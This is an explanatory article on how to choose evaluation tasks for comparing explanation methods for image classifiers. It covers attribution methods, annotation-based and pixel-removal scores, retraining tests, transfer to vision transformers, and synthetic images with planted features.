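# Choosing evaluation tasks for comparing explanation methods for image classifiers

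## Explanation methods for image classifiers and the parts of an evaluation task

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading those numbers, so explanation methods try to recover the reason. Some mark the parts of a picture that mattered to a decision, while others show what a component inside the network responds to.

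Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Deciding which method to trust therefore requires an evaluation task, which is a test made up of particular images, a classifier and a scoring method. The explanation method that scores best can change with the task.

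### Inside a classifier

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a typical eight-layer network of the period on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The network's earlier layers slide small learned filters across the previous layer's output, then apply the ReLU, max(z, 0), which turns negative results into zero. Each filter yields a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A "unit" is one of these numbers or, more loosely, a whole feature map.

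The final layer outputs a score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Below, S(x) is the score of the class in question on image x. Many methods explain the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*).

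### How the methods work

An attribution method assigns each pixel or region a number for its importance to the output, and a saliency map displays those numbers as an image. In *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) sort methods for already trained networks into three families. The first sends a signal backwards from the output score to the pixels, the second weights the feature maps of a late layer, and the third alters the image and records how the score changes.

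The gradient is the simplest member of the backward family. For each pixel it is the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Simonyan and colleagues computed the whole map with a single backward pass, taking the gradient's absolute value and keeping the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. However, the gradient can be zero where the pixel matters most. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-pixel function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel is responsible for the entire score.

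Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. This produces sharper maps, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as 0, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, changes the backward pass itself. The survey *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) sets out the difference at each ReLU. The ordinary gradient gets through only if the unit was active on the way forward. An older technique, deconvolution, lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation demands both, and the result is a crisp, detailed picture. (Gomez and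 Mouchère treat the gradient and deconvolution as equivalent in ReLU networks, but the derivation by Simonyan and colleagues shows that the ReLU is exactly where they part.)

Integrated gradients deals with the flat-function problem by averaging. It starts from a reference image x′, usually black, moves in a straight line to the real image x, and averages the gradient along the way:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

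For the one-pixel function above, with a reference of 0, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. This equals the full score because the attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′). In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 calls to the network to compute the integral. They call x′ the "baseline", but "reference" is safer because "baseline" can also mean something a method has to outperform.

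SmoothGrad also averages, but over noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image n times, compute the gradient map each time, and take the mean, (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), where M is the gradient map. Judging the maps by eye, they found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range looked best and saw little further change beyond about 50 samples.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) belongs to the feature-map family. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of each feature map Aₖ in the last convolutional layer to get a weight wₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part, ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ). The result is a coarse map, a 14 × 14 grid for two common networks, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

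Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the classifier's answer became "tennis ball", because a ball in the photograph was still visible. The method is slow because each position requires a run of the network, and its maps depend on the size of the square. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows an example in which only the larger squares pick out the main subject.

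Two further techniques describe the network rather than a single decision. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Simonyan and colleagues, who credit the idea to Erhan and others in 2009, applied it to whole classes. They started with a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step to maximise S(x) − λ‖x‖², where the second term keeps the pixel values from growing too large. Natural exemplars are the images in a dataset that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest image patches for each feature map, and one of their sets shows that exemplars alone can be hard to interpret. The nine patches seemed to have little in common, and only the accompanying reconstructions, made by deconvolution, revealed that the feature map was responding to grass in the background.

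### Two pixels and several meanings of "important"

These methods give different answers about which pixel is more important even for a classifier with only two input pixels. Suppose the score is f = 3a + b and the image has a = 0 (black) and b = 1 (white), so f = 1.

| Method | Value for a | Value for b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion, black reference | 0 | 1 |
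| Integrated gradients or occlusion, white reference | −3 | 0 |

The gradient ranks a first, because brightening a would raise the score three times as fast as brightening b. Input times gradient assigns zero to a and the whole score to b, because all of the present score comes from b. Compared with a white reference, which would score 4, the image scores three points lower, entirely because of a. Every row is a correct statement about f, but the rows differ in whether "important" means what would change the score, what makes up the score, or what accounts for the difference from some other picture.

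Ancona and colleagues make the same point with an investment example. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the coefficients and choose the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and wanted to know where the final $115,000 came from, the answer would be $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the $10,000 as $1,000.) They are surely right to conclude that one has to define the goal of an attribution before comparing methods.

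Even with a fixed reference, explanation methods can give different results. Suppose two pixels have values a = 1 and b = 3, the score is min(a, b), and the reference is black. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients assigns the entire score of 1 to a. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the pixels could be switched on, assigns ½ to each. Occlusion assigns 1 to each, since blacking out either pixel reduces the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one of the first two results seems "somewhat subjective".

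Sarpong and Commey generalize this point. They argue that every attribution method makes choices about what the absence of a feature means, what to compare the image with, which path to follow between the two, which disturbances count as nearby, or what quantity to pass backwards through the network. Asking which of two methods is correct is therefore usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

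The thesis is sound as far as it goes, but a method can still be wrong. If the function is changed to f = b, the classifier ignores a. Every row of the table then gives a exactly zero, and a method that highlighted a would be wrong under any of these meanings. Sundararajan and colleagues state as an axiom that a variable on which the function does not depend must get no attribution. So an evaluation can be fair to methods with different assumptions if it tests something on which they should agree. Otherwise, its designers have to state one meaning of "important" and accept that they are testing methods for that meaning only.

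### The six parts of an evaluation task

An evaluation task consists of images, a classifier, a question, a ground truth, a score and baselines, each of which the researcher chooses. Suppose a researcher wants to compare Grad-CAM with integrated gradients. She collects 500 photographs of dogs and takes a network trained on ImageNet. Her question is which pixels raised the network's score for the dog's breed. She has annotators outline the dogs and uses the outlines as ground truth, the correct explanation against which she marks each map. Each method's score is the share of its maps whose brightest pixel falls inside the outline. As baselines, she computes the same share for maps of random values and maps of detected edges.

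The ranking of methods may change with the images. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, ran many methods and quality measures on eight datasets and found that results varied significantly between datasets. They advise running new tests for each use. Even the background can matter. In the maps that Smilkov and colleagues inspected, guided backpropagation was the sharpest method but tended to fail on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. They judged the maps only by eye, but their observation suggests that a collection of studio portraits would favour SmoothGrad and a collection of street scenes would favour guided backpropagation.

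A different classifier may rely on different pixels of the same photograph, so the correct map may differ too. The classifier also determines whether the methods produce different maps at all. Ancona and colleagues prove that input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and two related methods coincide on a linear model (with a black reference, as in the table above). They also found the methods equivalent in practice on a shallow network that classified film reviews. The classifier must also stay the same throughout a test. Some tests delete the pixels that a method rates highest, retrain the network on the damaged images and measure how far its accuracy falls. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained network can learn to use other parts of the picture, so the test measures what information the data contain rather than what the original network used.

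The question also affects the comparison. Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a cat and a dog and asked for the evidence for each animal. Grad-CAM highlighted each animal in turn, while guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for both. The researcher's photographs could not have revealed this difference because each contains only one dog. If she asked what a given unit responds to, she would be comparing feature visualisations with natural exemplars, and saliency maps would be mostly irrelevant.

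The ground truth is the most difficult part, because nobody knows it for an ordinary photograph. An outline of the dog records where the dog is, but the classifier may have used the lawn. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. A score based on a box around the butterfly counts this as a fault of the method, though the leaf may well have contributed to the decision. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of a test that separated errors of the method from errors of the model or side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms. Testing is still necessary, however, as Gevaert and colleagues found that methods with strong theoretical support do not necessarily outperform methods that need less computation. Experimenters can instead establish a ground truth by constructing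 images with a planted feature, which they tie to the label so that the classifier has to rely on it.

The scoring rule determines which qualities of a map count. The brightest-pixel rule does not penalize a map that is scattered everywhere else, whereas a rule that measured the share of total brightness inside the outline would. A rule that required accuracy to the pixel would put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage from the start. Ancona and colleagues show that the winner can also change within a single test. They removed pixels from a handwritten zero in the order in which each method ranked them. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the classifier's output changed faster under occlusion's ranking, and after that it changed more under the ranking from integrated gradients. The reported winner would therefore depend on whether a researcher stopped at ten pixels or a hundred.

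The final score means little without baselines. If dogs fill most of each image, a randomly chosen point will usually land on a dog, so a hit rate of 80% may be no better than chance. Edge maps are a useful baseline for catching a subtler error, since an explanation map may look right because it resembles the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues observe that multiplying a map by the image can add edges that were not in the gradient. A comparison with random values alone would miss this.

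### Three levels of evaluation

The researcher's task involves annotators, but nobody uses the explanations for anything. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) addresses whether somebody should, and distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, real users do their real work with the explanations. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the experimenter measures whether they make fewer errors. The natural comparison is with explanations a human colleague would write. Experts' time is expensive and the experiments are hard to design, though giving the experts a shorter or partial version of the job reduces the burden. A good result is direct evidence that the explanations help with that job, but only weak evidence about other jobs.

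Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. The participants can be lay people, which makes the study cheaper and the sample larger. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the classifier's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Such experiments support more general conclusions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow under time pressure. Whether a conclusion also holds in the hospital depends on whether the simpler task preserves what is essential to the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the question of which factors determine this among the field's open problems.

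Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, rather than people, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. It is the cheapest of the three levels and needs no ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure, and acceptable when a method is still immature or when human experiments would be unethical. It shows only that one method does better than another on the measure. They argue that at all three levels the claim of the research should match the type of evaluation, so a paper that claims to help doctors cannot rest on a score computed without people.

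The order of the levels reflects their definition of interpretability as the ability to explain in terms a human can understand. Under that definition, a test without people can only be a proxy. Faithfulness, however, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier used. It is a fact about the classifier, and people judge it poorly. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations over methods that may reflect the network's behaviour better. A score computed against a known correct answer is therefore direct evidence for a claim about faithfulness, while user satisfaction is only a proxy.

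## Tasks on ordinary photographs: human annotations and pixel removal

When nobody knows which pixels a classifier used, researchers test a saliency map indirectly, in one of two ways. They have people mark the object in the photograph and check whether the map highlights it, or they remove the pixels that the map rates highest and measure how far the classifier's score falls. Both methods are popular because they don't need specially built images, but either can give a correct map a poor score.

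### Scoring a map against a marked region

The simplest test of the first sort is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It applies the brightest-pixel rule. The experimenter picks a category that appears in the photograph, say "dog", and counts a hit if the map for that category peaks on one of the annotated dogs. The accuracy for each category is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the mean over all categories. Zhang and colleagues also counted peaks up to 15 pixels outside the marked region as hits, to avoid penalising CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM whose maps were only seven cells across.

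The game can be very easy. A baseline that always points at the centre of the image, without using the classifier, scored 69.5% on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection with boxes drawn around the objects. The gradient, with the network VGG16, scored only 6.5 points more, at 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on a difficult subset, in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On this subset, the centre baseline scored 42.6%, the gradient 56.8%, and their best method 66.8%. A method can therefore beat the centre baseline by up to 57.4 points on the subset, compared with 30.5 on the full test set.

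Intersection over union takes more of the map into account. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to blur the map slightly and keep its K brightest pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The score is the number of pixels in both the kept area and the object, divided by the number in either. If the object has 100 pixels and 60 of the map's top 100 fall on it, the intersection is 60, the union is 100 + 100 − 60 = 140, and the score is 0.43. A common threshold for success is 0.5, which with this choice of K requires two thirds of the kept pixels to fall on the object.

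The pointing game and the box task ranked two versions of the same method in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues developed both versions, which pass a signal backwards through only the network's positive weights. The contrastive version also subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves the parts that distinguish the elephant from other things. With the network GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on VOC, against 79.3% for the plain version. The box task was to put a box around the main object of an ImageNet photograph, with success defined as an intersection over union of 0.5. There the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images, against 38.7% for the plain version. Its map often covered only the most distinctive part of the object, which was enough for pointing but made the box too small.

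### The baseball bat

Both scores assume that the classifier recognises an object from the object's own pixels. Kim and colleagues describe a classifier trained to detect baseball bats. It may have learned that a bat usually appears with a hitter and a glove, and may never use the bat itself. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and the glove and be counted as wrong against the annotation, while a map that highlighted the bat would get full marks despite being false.

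High accuracy on test photographs does not rule this out, because hitters and gloves accompany bats there too. Kim and colleagues add that people use saliency maps partly to find out whether a classifier relies on such shortcuts, so the test is least reliable when the classifier does rely on one, which is when the maps would be most useful. I think this is the decisive objection to using annotations to measure faithfulness.

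The early pointing-game results may include correct maps that were scored as failures. Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures, in which the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet and the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They explain both by noting that the objects in each pair usually appear together. If the network did use the faucet to recognise sinks, the map correctly showed this.

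Annotations are still informative in some cases. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) observe in *RISE* that a good explanation should score high in the pointing game if the classifier has learned to rely on objects. The experimenter then needs separate evidence of that reliance, for instance that the classifier still recognises the bat when the players are edited out. Annotations are also the right standard when the goal is to locate objects, as it was for Zhang and colleagues, or to find out whether a classifier attends to what a person would. In the last case, a low score may be due to the classifier rather than the explanation method.

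Tests that combine several photographs can rely on a weaker assumption. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) builds on a test by Arias-Duart and colleagues, who arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic. Two show the target class, say tabby cats, and two show other classes, such as sports cars. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the cat photographs, so an even spread scores 0.5. The test needs no hand-drawn outlines, and it still works if the classifier recognises cats by the sofa, because the sofa is in the cat photograph. It does assume that the evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs with that label. This is plausible for cats and cars but less so for another mosaic, which pairs Bernese mountain dogs with the similar Greater Swiss mountain dogs.

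### Eight annotated collections

Most annotated photographs show everyday objects. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled eight collections with a wider range of tasks.

| Collection | Images | Task | Source of the marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5,000 | Man or woman | Annotators |
| Environment | 5,000 | Natural or urban scene | Annotators |
| Disease | 5,250 | Lung nodule or none | Radiologists |
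| Cancer | 361 | Pancreatic tumour or none | Medical student, checked by a radiologist |
| Security | 17,654 | Prohibited item in an X-ray image or none | Security inspectors (boxes) |
| Pet | 7,390 | 37 breeds | Extracted foreground |
| Action | 11,511 | 127 actions | Extracted foreground |
| Object | 4,318 | 20 categories | Extracted foreground |

The last three treat the foreground as a stand-in for an explanation, so the baseball-bat objection applies to them in full. It also applies to the others, including the radiologists' outlines. In the pancreas collection, the healthy scans and the tumour scans come from different sources, so a classifier could separate them by some trait of the source and ignore the tumour, a weakness the benchmark's designers acknowledge.

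The variety of images provides evidence of how much a ranking depends on them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested six attribution methods on the network ResNet-18. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM ranked first on the security images, with 70%, and last on the object photographs, with 22%. Integrated gradients ranked last on the environment photographs and first on the object photographs. The ranking also changed with the score used. On the gender photographs, integrated gradients had the highest intersection over union of the six methods and the lowest pointing accuracy.

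The medical images are hard for every method. On the pancreas scans, the best intersection over union with ResNet-18 was 0.12. *Saliency-Bench* states in its text that Grad-CAM has an advantage on the two medical collections, but in its results table Grad-CAM has the lowest overlap of the six methods on both. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. On the object photographs, the methods' overlap averaged about 0.5, yet their brightest pixels hit the object only 22 to 33% of the time, which is odd. The table has no row for random maps or for pointing at the centre, so a reader cannot tell how much of any score is due to chance.

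### Deleting and inserting pixels

Removal tests do not need human annotations. In the deletion test defined by Petsiuk and colleagues, the experimenter sets the pixels with the highest scores in the map to zero, runs the classifier, and records the probability of the original class. The experimenter repeats this with the next-highest pixels until the whole image is blank, then plots the probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones that matter to the classifier, the curve drops early and the area under it is small.

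Suppose a photograph of a dog consists of four equal blocks: head, body, grass and sky. Map A ranks them in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse. The classifier might respond as follows.

| Fraction removed | Probability of "dog", map A | Probability of "dog", map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

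If we join the points with straight lines, the area under them is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.23 for map A and 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0) = 0.69 for map B. Map A scores better because its area is smaller.

The insertion test reverses this process. It starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels, highest-rated first, so a large area is good. In the example, with a blank start, the score for map A reaches 0.60 with the head alone and 0.80 with head and body, and the area is 0.69. Gevaert and colleagues include in their comparison a further variant that deletes the lowest-rated pixels first, so a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible. This variant checks whether the lowest-rated pixels are unimportant, which ordinary deletion hardly tests.

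Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to evaluate their own attribution method, RISE. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks, records the class probability for each masked image, and averages the masks with those probabilities as weights. A pixel therefore gets a high value if the classifier tends to be confident when that pixel is visible. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier, RISE did better than Grad-CAM and occlusion on both tests. Its deletion area was 0.108, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion, and its insertion area was 0.727, compared with 0.677 and 0.662.

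Deletion and insertion can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few important regions, whereas insertion favours more spread-out maps because they add helpful secondary detail early. Accordingly, RISE did best on insertion in that comparison, and the paper's own method, which produces sharper maps, did best on deletion. The paper recommends deletion as the better test because it starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from a black image, which is very unlike a natural one. This argument is reasonable, but the recommendation also favours the paper's own method.

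### Unnatural images and the choice of replacement

A photograph with a region blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may respond to the black shape as well as to the loss of what was there. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region inserted on a plain canvas, which a classifier may take for a balloon. The same effect can distort the results of deletion. If the blacked-out regions raise the score for "balloon", the probability of "dog" falls even though the evidence for the dog is intact.

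Petsiuk and colleagues start their insertion test from a blurred image because blurring leaves no sharp edges. For deletion, they found that blurring small regions does not help, because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings. They set the deleted pixels to a constant instead. Gevaert and colleagues delete at most 15% of the pixels, which keeps the images closer to real ones but does not test how a map ranks the remaining 85%. They also cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which scores depended heavily on whether zeros or random noise replaced the pixels.

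The replacement value can also favour particular methods. RISE estimates importance by dimming pixels to zero, and the deletion test measures it by setting pixels to zero. Integrated gradients with a black reference similarly compares the image with a black one. These methods measure nearly the same thing as the test, unlike the plain gradient. RISE also won the insertion test, which starts from a blurred image, so the shared value cannot fully explain its success. Petsiuk and colleagues did not test how much the shared value contributed.

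The problem is clearest with black objects. If zero means black, setting the pixels of a black ball to zero changes nothing. When a map correctly ranks the ball first, the curve therefore starts flat and the map scores poorly. As a result, the test doesn't penalize input times gradient for failing to highlight black balls.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain), the retraining test mentioned earlier, as a remedy in 2019. It replaces the deleted pixels with the mean colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures that network's accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with blank patches, the patches should no longer disrupt its predictions. If its accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it needs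 a new network for each combination of method and fraction of pixels removed, so testing five methods at five fractions requires 25 rounds of training.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose every fire engine in a collection is red and carries a ladder, and the original network relies only on the colour. A correct map marks the red panels. Once those panels are removed from the images, the retrained network learns to recognise the ladder, so its accuracy barely changes and the correct map appears worthless. A map that marked both the panels and the ladder would score better, although the original network did not use the ladder. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison for this reason.

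They also doubt that retraining makes the blank patches uninformative, since a patch's shape and position can reveal the class. If a map highlights exactly the pixels of a fire engine, deleting them leaves a grey silhouette that the new network can learn. When only one feature predicts the label, ROAR comes closest to measuring what the original network used. Experimenters can create this condition by planting features.

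### From convolutional networks to transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, which slide filters over the image. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them through learned weights called attention. In the August 2026 preprint *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues examine whether the ranking of methods carries over to these newer networks. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. One network, ResNet-50, was purely convolutional. The other seven included the standard transformer ViT-B/16, a convolutional hybrid and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Two of the methods work only on the standard transformer,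 so 11 could be compared across all eight networks.

They scored the maps with the pointing game, using the box around each object. For six of the methods, they also measured the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. One of the six, VarGrad, is a variant of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradient maps instead of their mean. The table shows both scores for three methods and four networks, with the pointing game first.

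| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

The pointing game was too easy on these photographs. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point scores about 0.6, and eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM hit the box every time on the transformer Swin-B, yet only about half of its map's brightness lay on the object. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network under the stricter score, which measures this share of brightness.

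Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings of explanation methods carry over only weakly from one network to another. In the pointing game, the rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. This may be partly due to the test itself, since methods that all score between 0.92 and 0.98 are too close to rank reliably.

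On the stricter score, rank correlations calculated from the published values for the six methods are at least 0.8 between ResNet-50 and five of the other networks, including ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. The correlations between ResNet-50 and the two EfficientViT networks are slightly below zero. This suggests that the ranking from ResNet-50 fails mainly on one transformer design, though the calculation covers only six methods and does not account for noise.

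The baseball-bat objection applies even to this finding, because a faithful map would score lower on EfficientViT if that network relied more on backgrounds. Nishankar and colleagues instead attribute the drop to Grad-CAM, which needs feature maps that vary across positions. On 20 images, EfficientViT's final feature map varied about half as much as Swin's. VarGrad's score of 0.57 on EfficientViT-B2 shows that the two methods disagree about that network, but comparing their maps with an outline cannot show which is right. The study also includes only one convolutional network, and its networks differ in size as well as design.

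A removal score might have helped, but the one Nishankar and colleagues used could not distinguish the methods. For each image, they altered 20 random sets of 224 values and correlated the change in the classifier's output with the importance the map assigned to those values. The average correlations lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no evidence that any method differed from the others (p = 0.57). Each set is less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 image, so the changes in output may have been too small to measure. They limit their conclusion to these settings and leave other set sizes to future work.

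## Building images in which the decisive feature is known

Experimenters can avoid the baseball-bat problem by building images in which they know what the classifier relies on. They choose a feature, make it the only cue that predicts the label, and train a classifier. Before scoring the maps, they change one feature at a time to verify that the classifier's output depends on the planted feature. Any of these steps can fail without a visible sign. Most often, the classifier finds another cue that works equally well.

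### Planting the only cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a collection of X-rays in which most of the cancer cases come from a specialist centre that prints a timestamp on its images. A classifier may learn to use the timestamp. To find out whether saliency maps would reveal this, an experimenter might add a watermark to every cancer image in a clean collection and check whether the maps highlight it. But the tumours still predict the label, so a classifier could be just as accurate using only the tumours. A map that ignored the watermark would then be correct.

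Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a published test by Adebayo and colleagues, which placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the label. A classifier reached high accuracy from the backgrounds alone, so Adebayo and colleagues took the background to be the correct explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it also reached high accuracy from the animals alone, which meant the test had no single correct explanation map.

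They solve this by weakening the original cues before adding a new one. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, which limits any classifier that ignores the new cue to an expected accuracy of max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so nothing in the original image, including tumours, predicts them. The experimenter then adds the watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer". Barring luck, a classifier that scores well above 50% must be using the watermark. Even with only 200 test images, a classifier that ignored the watermark would reach 60% about three times in a thousand and 95% practically never.

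The decisive feature can still lie outside the region where the experimenter put the cue. If one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other has one at the bottom, the classifier may use only the top edge and predict the second class whenever that edge is empty. The correct map for an image of the second class then highlights the empty top edge, and a test that accepted only the visible watermark would count that map as wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere the manipulation could have changed an image of any class.

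Cutting an object out of an image can also leave information about it behind. If the hole is dog-shaped, a classifier can recognise the dog from the background pixels along its outline. The choice of feature matters too, because a network may not learn a cue that people notice immediately. For example, Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to use texture where a person might expect them to use shape.

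### Checking what the classifier relies on

If the images contain another cue that the experimenter overlooked, high accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the planted feature. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, checked for such cues in images they made by pasting cut-out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, onto scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each pairing of object and scene class, or 100,000 in all. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the images. With ten classes, guessing would give 10% accuracy.

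| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each classifier failed completely without its own target and did slightly better without the other part of the picture. These results on the dataset, known as BAM, support the claim that objects matter much more to one classifier than to the other.

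A finer version of the experiment shows that a classifier can learn other cues even when one feature identifies a class perfectly. Yang and Kim put a dog into every image of one scene class, bamboo forest, and trained a new scene classifier. They repeated this with dogs in two classes, then three, up to all ten. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered the accuracy on them only from 97% to 78%, because the classifier had also learned to recognise the bamboo. Yang and Kim had expected the dog to lose importance gradually as it became more common. In their figures, however, removing it lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when it appeared in six classes or fewer, and made almost no difference when it appeared in seven or more. The check therefore supports a distinction between important and unimportant dogs better than it supports a ranking of all ten classifiers.

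Removal checks also use unnatural images, which is Zhou and colleagues' objection to the test on plain grey. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) solves this problem by including the altered images in the training set. Its computer-drawn birds have five removable parts (beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail), and some of the training birds lack one or more of them, so the classifier has already been trained on birds with missing parts when it is tested. A bird without a beak could belong to several species, so its training label gives equal probability to every species that has the remaining parts.

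Changing one feature at a time can also miss redundant cues. Suppose a classifier answers "fire engine" if it sees either red paint or a ladder. If an image contains both, removing only one doesn't change the answer, so the check would suggest that both are irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues raise this case against deletion scores, and it applies equally to verification. An experimenter who suspects a second cue has to remove the two together as well as separately.

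### Results from pasted objects and altered photographs

Yang and Kim know only that a feature is more important in one situation than in another, so all their scores are comparisons. The first score is the map's average brightness on the object for the object classifier, minus the same average for the scene classifier. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. The guided backpropagation maps changed very little, and the outline of the dog remained visible whether or not the dog mattered to the classifier.

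For the second score, they compared the scene classifier's maps for images with and without the object. The object matters less to this classifier than the piece of scene it covers, so that region of the map should be darker when the object is present. They counted how often this happened, and random regions gave about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. The gradient had done poorly on the first score, so its rank depends on which score is used.

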